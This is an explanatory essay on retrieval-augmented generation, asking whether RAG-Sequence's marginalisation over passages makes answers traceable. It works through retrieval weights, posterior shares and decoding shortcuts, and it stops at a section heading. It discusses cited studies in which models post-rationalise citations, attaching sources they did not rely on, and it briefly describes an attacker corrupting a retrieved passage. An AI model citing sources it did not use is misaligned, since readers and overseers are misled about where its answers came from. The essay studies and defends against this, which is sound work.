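# Does marginalising over retrieved passages make retrieval-augmented answers more traceable to their sources?

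## Retrieval-augmented answers and what it means to trace them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component picks a few short texts from a large collection when a user asks a question, and a language model writes an answer with those texts as input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. Technology companies have since built it into search engines, virtual assistants and in-house question-answering tools, as *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) reports. Part of its appeal is that readers can check an answer against the documents. It is harder to tell which document an answer came from, and whether a reader can do so depends on how the system combines the documents and on what "came from" means.

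### Retriever and generator

The retriever is the search component. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, it searches a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turns the question into a long list of numbers, and another does the same for every passage. The better the two lists match, the higher the passage scores. The retriever returns the K highest-scoring passages, with K set to five or ten during training. It scores the passages before any answer is generated, so the score can reflect only how well a passage fits the question.

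The generator is the language model that writes the answer. It takes the question and passage text as input and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities determine the probability of any complete answer.

The generator also has parametric memory, which is knowledge acquired in training and stored in its numerical parameters. Lewis and colleagues showed how far the passages can override this memory by swapping one Wikipedia for another without retraining the generator. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each post. The system correctly named the 2016 leader 70% of the time when it used the 2016 Wikipedia, but only 12% of the time when it used the 2018 Wikipedia. The passages therefore mostly determined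 the answers to those questions. For other questions, the generator can supply the answer from its training alone, and a reader cannot tell from the wording of an answer which kind of question it was.

### One prompt or one run per passage

Most systems today use concatenated RAG, which puts all K passages into a single prompt, one after another, and has the model answer once. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes this arrangement as typical. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Corallo and Papotti, 2026) notes that standard pipelines use relevance scores to choose the passages and then discard the scores. The generator therefore has no record that one passage scored far above another. It can connect facts from different passages, but the long prompt takes time to process, and models often struggle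 to integrate evidence scattered across it.

The alternative is to run the generator once per passage. With five passages, it runs five times, each time on the question and only one passage. RAG-Sequence, one of the two original forms in Lewis and colleagues' work, combines the results by marginalising, which means adding up the probabilities that the runs give to an answer, with each run weighted by the retriever's score for its passage. Oche and colleagues call the single prompt "early fusion" and the separate runs "late fusion".

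Late fusion is now the less common design, but engineers still use it when they have a reason not to combine the retrieved text. *REPLUG* (2023) used it because a prompt could hold only so many documents. It runs the language model on each document separately and averages the resulting next-token probabilities, weighted by similarity. Hu, Tang and colleagues' *CONCORD* (2026) uses it for privacy. Personal documents stay on the user's device, public ones stay in the cloud, and the two sides exchange scores for possible next tokens but no documents. Corallo and Papotti's system runs the passages in parallel for speed, alongside one run with no passage. It takes each next token from whichever run scores highest after an adjustment for retrieval, rather than summing across runs.

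### Why the answer does not show its source

Suppose someone asks a concatenated system what year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the retriever returns three passages. One contains the sentence "The tower opened in 1889". Another mentions that Paris built the tower for the World's Fair of 1889. The third is about how often the tower is repainted. The system answers "1889". The generator may have copied the year from the first passage, inferred it from the second, or drawn on both. It may also have used none of the passages, since the date is famous and will have appeared many times in its training data. The answer is the same in every case, and the system's probability for it doesn't show which case occurred, because the single run gives only one probability, conditioned on all three passages together.

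Many systems therefore instruct the model to cite its passages. But the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of its text, and the citation can change independently of the answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then added four words from the model's answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in the prompt. This shows that the citation was not a record of where the answer came from. The test does not identify the actual source, which could have been the Ledger passage or the model's memory both times.

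In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) copied internal signals between runs of an eight-billion-parameter model answering simple factual questions, to see which signals switched the citation on or off. Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals. They conclude that citing can run as a separate process in parallel with answering. They tested only one small model on single-fact questions, so it would be rash to generalise, but the result fits the Joker case well.

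### Support and reliance

A reader who wants to trace "1889" to a source may be looking for a passage that supports the answer or for one that the model relied on to produce it. A passage supports an answer if its text entails the answer, which a person can judge by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the model. The model relied on a passage if changing or removing that passage would have changed the answer or its probability. This depends on the particular model and occasion, so it cannot be determined from the texts alone.

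One established pair of terms for this divide is corroborative and contributive attribution, used in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). A corroborative source matches, paraphrases or entails the output, whichever model produced it. A contributive source is one whose absence would have made a difference. The paper's main definition of contributive attribution covers only training data, and compares the model with one that never trained on the source. An appendix extends this to text in the prompt, comparing the output with what the model would have written without the source.

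Worledge and colleagues offer two tests for whether losing a source changes an output enough for the source to count as contributing. One is a shift in the probability the model assigns to the output, and the other is a change in what the output claims. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The source contributed if losing it would change the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but by the second test it did not contribute if the answer would become "3,475,000 meters", because the claim is the same. Reliance covers both kinds of change.

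Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, draw a similar distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. Because faithfulness requires both, these terms do not correspond exactly to "corroborative" and "contributive". Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false. The misread text is a contributive source because it led to the statement, but a corroborative search may find no support for the statement. A citation to that text would be neither correct nor, by Wallat and colleagues' definition, faithful.

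| | The model relied on the passage | The model did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the answer** | Corroborative and contributive; a citation to it is correct and faithful | Corroborative only; a citation to it is correct but unfaithful |
| **The passage does not support the answer** | Contributive only, as when the model misreads it | Neither; a citation to it is simply wrong |

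The top right cell causes the most trouble, and Wallat and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the capital of Germany. The model answers Berlin and cites a document that contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and then found a document that supported it, the citation is still correct, but the document had no part in producing the answer. They call this post-rationalisation. The answer and the citation are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from reading them which one occurred.

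The same gap causes a dispute about methods that score passages by removing them. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) discuss a passage of software documentation that correctly says a command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-handling library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage doesn't change the answer, so the passage scores close to zero. Trinh and colleagues count that as a failure, because a system that drops low-scoring passages would drop evidence the reader needs. For Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a method works correctly when it finds no source in the prompt for an answer that came from memory. The two views are largely compatible, because the low score accurately reflects how little the model relied on the passage but is a poor guide to whether the passage supports the answer.

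A supporting passage is enough for someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital. Reliance matters to whoever has to maintain the system or answer for it, because it determines whether correcting an outdated passage will correct the answer and whether a false passage has influenced one. It also affects how much a citation should reassure a reader. Van Dort and Heuss imagine a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) argue in *Cited but Unused* that a passage lacks confirmatory power when it agrees with a claim it did not produce. This claim is too broad, since a sound pharmacology text confirms the interaction regardless of who wrote the answer. But a model that picks a citation to agree with what it has already written may pass over a document that disagrees, and the reader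 sees only the document it picked.

### Three views of the per-passage sum

Running the generator separately on each passage seems to solve the Eiffel Tower problem, because the final probability is then a sum with one term per passage. There are three views of what those terms reveal.

On the most hopeful view, summing over passages makes answers traceable by construction. The generator sees only one passage in each run, so whatever that run adds to the total came through that passage, and a reader can look up the amount. Two papers make passing remarks that support this view. Lewis and colleagues write that a memory of raw, readable text gives their model "a form of interpretability". *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that systems that handle one document at a time keep "exact citation provenance", though their answers are often less coherent and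 fluent. Neither paper reports a test of whether answers rely on the passages.

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, arguing that the weights record how the system computed a number and may not reflect which passages the answer relied on. For example, when the generator is given only the passage about repainting the tower, it will still answer "1889" with high probability if it has memorised the date. If the retriever also scored that passage highly, the sum will credit much of the answer to it, even though the date came from the generator's memory.

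On the strictest view, the only way to show that an answer relies on the retrieved passages is to change them and see how the answer responds, even in a per-passage system. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if part of the prompt led to a response, removing it should substantially affect that response. Abbas and colleagues instead replace a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and ask the question again. A model that still gives the original fact was answering from memory. Van Dort and Heuss doubt that even this is enough, because they think inputs and outputs alone cannot establish faithfulness and the researcher has to look inside the model. Their objection is strong when someone inspects a single answer, since text from a document and text from memory can be identical. It is weaker when an experiment compares the answers before and after an edit, because relying on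 the passages means that the answer changes when they do.

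## How RAG-Sequence combines per-passage answers

RAG-Sequence produces one number per retrieved passage for each candidate answer, and the dispute over traceability is about how to interpret those numbers. Suppose someone asks what year the bridge in a small town opened, and the retriever returns three passages. Passage A, ranked highest, is a history of the bridge's construction and mentions that workers completed the main span in 1930. Passage B is a newspaper report of the opening ceremony in 1932. Passage C is a short biography of the engineer, who left the town in 1931.

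### From search scores to retrieval weights

Lewis and colleagues used an existing retriever, the Dense Passage Retriever. It has two neural networks, both versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. One network turns the question into a vector, q(x), and the other turns a passage into a vector, d(z). Each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The passage's score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers at matching positions and adding up the 768 products.

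The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million of them in advance and store them in an index. For each question, it then computes only the question's vector and looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner products with it. The search is approximate because comparing the question with every passage would take too long.

An inner product can be any number, so the system needs a further step to get probabilities. That step is the softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

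w(z) = exp(score(z)) / Σ exp(score(z′))

Σ means "add up over the K retrieved passages", so the weights always sum to 1. Only the gaps between scores affect the weights, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. If passages A, B and C score 80.00, 79.31 and 78.21, their retrieval weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's score is about 2% higher than C's, but its weight is six times as large.

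Strictly, the sum should run over all 21 million passages. Lewis and colleagues include only the top K, so their formulas use an "approximately equal" sign. The standard open-source implementation, in the Transformers library from the software company Hugging Face, applies the softmax to the retrieved passages only. The weights therefore sum to 1 however poor the passages are, and they depend on K. If the system had retrieved only A and B, their scores and the two-to-one ratio between their weights would have stayed the same, but the weights would have been 0.667 and 0.333.

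### One likelihood per passage

The generator is BART-large, a language model with 406 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each run its input is one passage's title, that passage's text and then the question, with slashes between them, as Hugging Face's *RAG* documentation specifies. The run yields the per-passage likelihood l(z), which is the probability of the whole answer given that passage. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is a product with one factor per token:

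l(z) = p(y₁|x,z) × p(y₂|x,z,y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x,z,y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The generator can score an answer it did not write. Software can feed it any string and read off the probability of each token in turn, so even an answer that the generator would never produce from passage C has a likelihood under passage C.

RAG-Sequence then multiplies each likelihood by the retrieval weight and adds up the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ w(z) l(z)

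In the bridge example, the generator strongly favours "1932" given the newspaper report. Given the construction history, it moderately favours "1930" but still assigns "1932" some probability. The biography supports neither date.

| Passage | w(z) | l(z) for "1932" | w(z)l(z) for "1932" | l(z) for "1930" | w(z)l(z) for "1930" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (construction) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
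| B (opening) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C (engineer) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.40 | | 0.325 |

"1932" wins by 0.40 to 0.325. Passage B contributes only 0.27 to its score, so "1932" would have lost without passage A's contribution. A passage cannot contribute more than its retrieval weight, however plainly it states the answer, so B could have contributed at most 0.3.

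The sum corresponds to a simple random process: draw one passage, using the retrieval weights as probabilities, and write the entire answer from that passage alone. Lewis and colleagues describe this as "assuming the same document is responsible for all tokens". The system calculates the probability of drawing each passage and writing the answer from it, then adds these probabilities without actually drawing a passage. Lewis and colleagues also trained the system to raise this sum for correct answers, so nobody had to label the right passage for each question.

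### The posterior share

If the random process ran 1,000 times on the bridge question, about 600 runs would pick passage A, and 120 of those would produce "1932". About 300 would pick B, and 270 of those would produce "1932". The other 100 would pick C, and 10 of those would produce "1932". In total, 400 runs would produce "1932", and 270 of them, or 67.5%, would have used passage B.

This 67.5% is B's posterior share for "1932". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives it directly:

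r(z) = p(z|x,y) = w(z) l(z) / p(y|x)

The retrieval weight is the probability that the process drew a particular passage, given only the question. The posterior share is that probability given both the question and the answer. The shares for a given answer sum to 1 because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators.

| Passage | Retrieval weight | Posterior share for "1932" | Posterior share for "1930" |
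|---|---|---|---|
| A (construction) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.923 |
| B (opening) | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.046 |
| C (engineer) | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

Retrieval weights and posterior shares are easy to confuse because both assign fractions to the same passages, but an interface that displayed the wrong one would mislead its users. The retrieval weight is highest for the construction history whichever year the system gives. The posterior shares depend on the answer, and for "1932" they are largest for the newspaper report, even though it had half the construction history's retrieval weight.

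The ratio of a passage's share to its weight, r(z)/w(z), equals l(z)/p(y|x), the answer's likelihood under that passage divided by its weighted average likelihood over all the retrieved passages. For "1932" the ratio is 0.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C. A passage's share is above its weight when the generator gives the answer a higher probability with that passage than on average, and below it when the probability is lower. Every share equals its weight only if the answer is equally likely under every retrieved passage.

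The shares are relative. If the likelihoods of "1932" had been 0.0002, 0.0009 and 0.0001, B's share would still be 0.675, even though the system would have given the answer almost no probability. Readers therefore need to see p(y|x) as well as the shares. The choice of K affects the shares less than it affects the weights. Retrieving only A and B would raise B's share slightly, to 0.692, but the ratio of B's share to A's would stay at 2.25, because it depends only on those two passages' scores and likelihoods.

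### RAG-Token and a new draw for every token

Lewis and colleagues' other formula, RAG-Token, uses the same retriever and generator but changes the random process. Instead of drawing one passage for the whole answer, it draws a new one before each token, always with the original retrieval weights. The sum over passages therefore moves inside the product over tokens:

p(y|x) ≈ Π [ Σ w(z) p(yᵢ|x,z,y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

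where Π means "multiply over all tokens of the answer". The generator still reads one passage at a time, but the system merges the runs after every token, and all runs continue from the same partial answer.

To compare the two formulas on the bridge question, suppose the generator writes a year as two tokens, "19" and then the last two digits. The token probabilities below multiply to give the likelihoods already used for "1932".

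| Passage | w(z) | Probability of "19" | Probability of "32" after "19" | l(z) for "1932" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (construction) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| B (opening) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C (engineer) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

RAG-Token averages each column separately. The weighted average is 0.86 for "19" and 0.4325 for "32", so "1932" gets 0.86 × 0.4325, or about 0.372, while "1930" gets about 0.346. "1932" still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.075 to 0.026. Passage B made "19" more likely than the other passages did, so RAG-Sequence in effect gives B more weight for the next token. RAG-Token uses the same passage weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for every token, so even a passage that gave the answer's opening zero probability would keep its full weight for the rest.

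RAG-Token also has no single posterior share for a whole answer. With three passages and two tokens, there are nine possible sequences of draws, and with five passages and twenty tokens there are about 95 trillion. The system can instead report a separate set of shares for each token. For "19", the shares of passages A, B and C are 0.558, 0.349 and 0.093, and for "32" they are 0.347, 0.624 and 0.029. Lewis and colleagues plotted such shares while their system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages. One passage, which mentioned *A Farewell to Arms*, had a high share as the system wrote that title, and another had a high share for *The Sun Also Rises*.

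The two formulas give the same result when the answer is a single token, since one draw per token is then one draw per answer. This was the case in Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking task, where the only possible outputs were labels such as "supports" and "refutes". On short factual questions, the choice of formula made little difference to accuracy. RAG-Sequence gave 44.5% exact matches on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, against 44.1% for RAG-Token, and it scored slightly higher on three of the four question sets. RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues, which often combine two facts.

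RAG-Sequence's accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising as the system retrieved more passages, while RAG-Token's peaked at ten. One plausible reason, which Lewis and colleagues did not test, is that an irrelevant passage quickly loses influence in RAG-Sequence's sum over whole answers but not in RAG-Token's token-by-token sum.

### Thorough and Fast Decoding

The candidate answers in the example so far were given, but a real system has to search for them among all the strings the generator could write. How it searches can change both the answer and the shares.

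The simplest search is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number (the beam size) of the best partial answers. Either works directly for RAG-Token, because averaging the runs gives one list of next-token probabilities at each step. For RAG-Sequence, Lewis and colleagues write that the likelihood "does not break into a conventional per-token likelihood", so a single beam search does not work. They run a separate search for each passage, pool the answers and compare them.

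Suppose the generator's most probable answer from passage C is "1931", with probability 0.5. Greedy decoding then yields "1930" from A, "1932" from B and "1931" from C. So far, the system has computed the likelihood of each answer under the passage that produced it, but not the likelihood of "1932" under A or of "1930" under B.

In Thorough Decoding, the system takes each answer in the pool and runs the generator again on every passage whose search did not produce that answer, to get the missing likelihoods. It then computes the full sum for each answer, which gives the totals in the table above, 0.40 for "1932" and 0.325 for "1930". The total for "1931" must be lower than both. The other two years leave it a probability of at most 0.3 under A and 0.05 under B, so its total is at most 0.245.

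Fast Decoding skips the extra runs and treats every missing likelihood as zero. Each year in the example then has only one term left:

- "1930" scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, all from passage A.
- "1932" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, all from passage B.
- "1931" scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, all from passage C.

The system now answers "1930", and the construction history appears to be its source, even though the retriever, generator and passages are unchanged. The answer changed because Fast Decoding discarded the 0.12 that "1932" should have received through passage A, where it was not the most probable answer.

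Fast Decoding also makes answers look more traceable to a single passage than they are. If only one passage's search produced an answer, that passage gets a 100% share, because the shortcut sets all the other terms to zero. For "1930", the shortcut gives A 100%, which is close to its share of 92.3% in the full sum. For "1932", it gives B 100%, although B's true share is 67.5% and nearly a third of the answer's probability comes through A. A developer who computes shares from these truncated sums could easily mistake this effect of the shortcut for evidence that the answer came from one passage.

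Fast Decoding exists because the extra runs in Thorough Decoding take a lot of computation. With 50 passages and greedy decoding, the pool can hold up to 50 different answers, and completing the sums can require up to 2,450 extra likelihoods. Lewis and colleagues used Thorough Decoding with these settings for question answering, where answers are short. For quiz clues and full-sentence answers, they used Fast Decoding with ten passages and a beam size of four, and report that Thorough Decoding did not improve performance. Performance here means text quality, so the finding does not show that the two methods would assign the same sources.

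They did not combine greedy search with Fast Decoding, as the bridge example does. A wider beam makes the error less likely. If "1932" is the runner-up under passage A, a beam of two will keep it, and its Fast score rises to at least 0.39, enough to win. The error still occurs whenever a passage makes an answer fairly likely but not likely enough to stay in the beam.

Thorough Decoding computes the full sum over the retrieved passages for every answer in the pool, but the pool may not contain the best answer. Suppose each of the three passages had a different most probable answer, with probability 0.5, while "1933" had probability 0.4 under all three. The sum for "1933" would be 0.4, and no other answer could exceed 0.34. Greedy search would leave "1933" out of the pool because it is not the most probable answer under any single passage, so Thorough Decoding would never score it.

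### Computing the sequence sum from left to right

Separate searches are not the only option, because the sequence sum does break down token by token if the passage weights change along the way. An appendix to *RetGen* (2021), which describes a method for training a retriever and a generator together, sets out the derivation. The system starts from the retrieval weights and repeats two steps for each token:

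1. Average the runs' probabilities for the next token, using the current passage weights.
2. Once it has chosen a token, multiply each passage's weight by the probability that token had under the passage, and divide by the average from step 1 so that the weights again sum to 1.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule again, with a single token as the new information. For the bridge question it gives the following figures.

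| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average probability of the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | |
| After "19" | 0.558 | 0.349 | 0.093 | 0.860 |
| After "32" | 0.300 | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.465 |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.860 × 0.465, gives 0.40, which is the RAG-Sequence total for "1932". The product always equals the total because each average is the probability of the text up to and including the new token, divided by the probability of the text before it. When the averages are multiplied, the intermediate probabilities cancel and only p(y|x) remains. The last row contains the posterior shares because the weights after the last token are, by definition, the probabilities of each passage given the question and the complete answer.

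*RetGen* writes the same update as a correction factor on the original retrieval weight. The factor is the probability of the text so far given one passage, divided by the average of that probability over all passages. After "19" it is 0.93 for A and C and 1.16 for B. After "32" it is 0.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 0.25 for C, the same ratios of share to weight as before. The update adds negligible computation because the generator has already produced every probability it needs.

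Lewis and colleagues' remark about the per-token likelihood is therefore true only if "conventional" means that the passage weights stay fixed. If the weights are updated, one search can handle RAG-Sequence much as it handles RAG-Token, provided that each partial answer in the beam keeps its own weights. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026) generate answers to questions about images this way in *BERAG*. On the bridge question, a greedy search of this kind would write "19", then choose "32" (0.465) over "30" (0.378) to give "1932", with no extra scoring runs and no likelihoods set to zero. Like any greedy or beam search, it can still miss the most probable answer, because a probable opening may have only improbable continuations.

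The running weights also show where in an answer the shares moved. A's weight barely changed after "19", which all three passages made likely. It fell by almost half after "32", because the passages differ much only on the last two digits.

### What the standard software returns

Hugging Face added RAG to its Transformers library in November 2020, and version 5.9, from 2026, still includes both RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token. The library computes nearly everything needed to calculate the posterior shares, but it does not output the shares.

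Users normally get an answer by calling `generate`, which uses Thorough Decoding for RAG-Sequence. It returns only the answer's tokens, not the sums used to choose between the candidates. A user who wants those sums has to call the model itself, whose output includes `doc_scores`, the raw inner products before the softmax, and `logits`, the generator's raw scores for every possible token at every position.

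The documentation describes the logits as "possibly marginalized over all documents". In the library's 2020 source code, whether this happens depends on the model. RAG-Sequence returns separate logits for each passage and never merges them. RAG-Token merges them only if the user turns on `do_marginalize`, which is off by default. Leaving it off is better for tracing an answer, because the merged scores no longer contain the separate probabilities for each passage.

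If the user also supplies a finished answer, the model returns a loss, which measures how improbable that answer was. For RAG-Sequence at the default settings, the loss is the negative logarithm of p(y|x). The code adds the logarithm of a passage's weight once per answer in RAG-Sequence and once per token in RAG-Token, which is the difference between the two formulas.

To get the posterior shares, the user feeds the finished answer back into the RAG-Sequence model with `output_retrieved` switched on, so that the output identifies the passages. A softmax over `doc_scores` gives the retrieval weights. A softmax over each passage's logits gives the probability of every token in the answer, and the product of these probabilities is the answer's likelihood given that passage. Each passage's share is its weight times this likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the passages. The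 calculation has to skip the padding that fills out short answers, and it should also skip the marker that opens the text, because `generate` does so when it ranks candidates.

Two settings can change the result without warning. The library retrieves five passages by default, whereas Lewis and colleagues used 50 for their RAG-Sequence test results, so the default shares cover a much smaller set. The model's parameters also have to match the formula. An example in Hugging Face's documentation for version 4.57 loaded parameters trained for RAG-Token into the RAG-Sequence model. That code runs and returns plausible numbers, but the shares come from a model trained to draw a new passage for every token.

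## The view that marginalising makes answers traceable

The case for reading posterior shares as a record of an answer's sources starts from how the system is built.

### The argument from separate runs

In each run, the generator receives the question and one passage. In the bridge example, the newspaper report had no effect on the likelihood of "1932" given the construction history, because the report was not part of that run's input. A concatenated system cannot guarantee this, because its generator receives all three passages together and how it processes one may depend on the others.

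The split is also exact, since 0.12, 0.27 and 0.01 add up to the 0.40 for "1932". A system that concatenates the passages gives only a single probability, and dividing it among them takes a further procedure, such as removing passages and running the model again. A reader can check any entry in the RAG-Sequence sum separately, for example by giving the generator the question with only passage B and confirming that "1932" again gets a probability of 0.9.

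The order of the passages cannot matter when marginalising, because a sum is the same in any order, but it can matter a great deal in a concatenated prompt. In *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) placed one passage containing the answer among similar passages that lacked it, 10 or 20 in all. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they read everything in one prompt and the useful passage was neither at the beginning nor at the end, but its position made no difference when they read each passage separately.

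Separate runs also limit the effect of a bad passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) bases a defence on this. The system divides the passages into isolated groups and gets a response from each, so a few corrupted passages can affect only a few responses. In RAG-Sequence, a passage's retrieval weight limits its effect. Suppose an attacker rewrites the engineer's biography, which has a weight of 0.1, without changing its retrieval score. The total for "1932" can fall from 0.40 to no lower than 0.39, and the total for "1930" can rise from 0.325 to no higher than 0.415. That is enough to change the answer, which is why the defence also needs special rules for combining the responses. But a reader could see from the shares that 24% of the new answer's probability came through the biography.

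The passages are not quite isolated from one another. They share a fixed total weight, so adding one changes the weights of all the others. When a system merges the runs after every token, each run also continues from a partial answer that the other passages influenced. Only the likelihood each run gives to a particular finished answer depends on one passage alone.

### From readable passages to meaningful weights

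Lewis and colleagues made a more modest claim about their system's interpretability. They said that people can read and edit its memory because it is made of raw text rather than learned vectors. This is equally true of a system that concatenates passages. They also compared retrieved passages with the evidence annotators marked in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and found that the top passage came from a marked article in 71% of cases. This comparison tests the retriever and does not involve the posterior shares.

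Kim and Lee (2024) make the stronger claim in *RE-RAG* that RAG-Sequence "ensures the interpretability of the answer generation process". They prefer it to RAG-Token for this reason and for its higher accuracy.

"Ensures" is too strong. Lewis and colleagues describe an early failure in which, on some tasks such as story writing, the retriever learned during training to return the same passages whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore them, and the system performed the same as BART alone. The sum over passages would still have split exactly into one part per passage, but every per-passage likelihood would have been the same, so each passage's share would have equalled its retrieval weight. With this design, a reader can always follow the calculation, but the passages affect the answer only if the generator has learned to use them.

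### The Hemingway clue

Lewis and colleagues' plot of RAG-Token's passage shares for the Hemingway quiz clue best illustrates the hopeful view. The clue described *The Sun Also Rises* as a novel by the author of *A Farewell to Arms*. As the system began each title, the share of the passage naming that book peaked.

But after the first token of each title, the shares flattened across the passages. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the generator could finish a title from parametric memory once it had started. To check, they gave a BART model without retrieval the opening of the clue, as far as "The Sun". It completed the title, but repeated *The Sun Also Rises* where the other book should have been. When they extended the opening to include the "A" of the second title, it completed *A Farewell to Arms*.

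So the memory held both titles, and the passages seem to have influenced which one came next. The shares peaked where the system had to choose and flattened where memory was enough, as they should in a good tracing method. Still, this is only one clue, and the BART model was a separately trained baseline, so its memory may differ from that of the generator inside the RAG system. Lewis and colleagues also did not remove the passage that named *The Sun Also Rises* to see whether the title would disappear from the clue.

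A plot of RAG-Sequence's running weights would not show the flattening. Suppose two passages have equal retrieval weights, and "Sun" has a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Both formulas give the first passage an 89% share for that token. If "Also" then has a probability of 0.99 under both passages, RAG-Token's shares return to 50% each, because it draws a passage anew for each token. RAG-Sequence's shares stay at 89% and 11%, because they include the evidence from earlier tokens. Keeping those shares is reasonable if the first passage determined which title to write. But the final share can't show that the generator completed the title unaided, so a reader would have to look for tokens at which the running weights stopped changing.

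### BERAG and its learned weights

Chen and colleagues make the most developed recent case for marginalising. They complain, among other things, that it is hard to tell what each passage contributed in concatenated systems. Their system, BERAG, uses retrieved encyclopaedia passages to answer questions about images, such as a question about the plant in a photograph. Its generators are language models with seven or eight billion parameters that also accept images.

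BERAG replaces the retrieval weights with learned weights, which Chen and colleagues call the document prior. The generator processes the question together with each passage separately. A small added network turns the generator's internal representation of the last input token into a score, and a softmax over the passages turns the scores into weights. Because the generator processes the question and passage together, this score has a better chance of reflecting whether the passage helps than an inner product of two separately computed vectors. BERAG then updates the weights after each token by Bayes' rule, as in the left-to-right calculation for RAG-Sequence.

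Training raises the marginal probability of the correct answer. For each token of that answer, it pushes up a passage's weight in proportion to the token's probability under that passage. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 under one passage and 0.3 under another, the first push is three times as strong. Training also most improves the generator's use of passages that already have high weights, so the two effects reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues call this self-supervision because the formula contains no label for the right passage. When the generator can already produce an answer without the passages and gives it equal probability under each one, the pushes cancel out and that question doesn't change the weights.

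Chen and colleagues did use labels in another way. For the two main datasets, they trained on two passages per question and used the labels to make sure that one was the correct source. They did not have to tell the model which one, but it never had to learn from a pair in which neither passage helped.

### Accuracy with many passages

The two datasets are Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) and Infoseek. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL, an eight-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned once for concatenated prompts and once for BERAG. "Right passage retrieved" is the share of questions for which the retriever's top K results included the labelled source.

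| | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-VQA: right passage retrieved | 39.5% | 60.6% | 68.0% | 84.4% |
| E-VQA: concatenated score | 51.2 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 55.5 |
| E-VQA: BERAG score | 50.6 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 71.8 |
| Infoseek: right passage retrieved | 38.4% | 61.9% | 69.7% | 79.7% |
| Infoseek: concatenated score | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Infoseek: BERAG score | 38.4 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

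With 50 passages, BERAG leads the concatenated version by 16.3 points on E-VQA and 4.7 on Infoseek. The comparison somewhat favours BERAG, because Chen and colleagues trained the concatenated version on the retriever's top five passages, which did not always include the right one. On E-VQA, this fine-tuning lowered the score. The original Qwen3-VL scored 59.2 with 50 passages in its prompt, and BERAG's lead over it is still large, at 12.6 points. On Infoseek, BERAG's score falls after ten passages even though the right one is present more often, so the learned weights do not fully suppress the irrelevant passages.

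High accuracy counters the practical objection that separate runs lose too much quality to be worth using, but it is not evidence of traceability. Separate runs are also faster to begin answering when inputs are long. On Infoseek with 50 passages, the 90th-percentile time to first token was 10.5 seconds for BERAG and 35.2 seconds for the concatenated system.

Chen and colleagues also moved the labelled passage around a list of 20, for 256 E-VQA questions. Two untuned Qwen models that read all the passages in a single prompt lost more than ten points when the labelled passage was outside the first four places. BERAG's score stayed the same throughout, which was almost bound to happen because its formula does not include a passage's position. The experiment is more informative about concatenated systems, which are still sensitive to order even with recent models.

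### Whether the weights find the evidence

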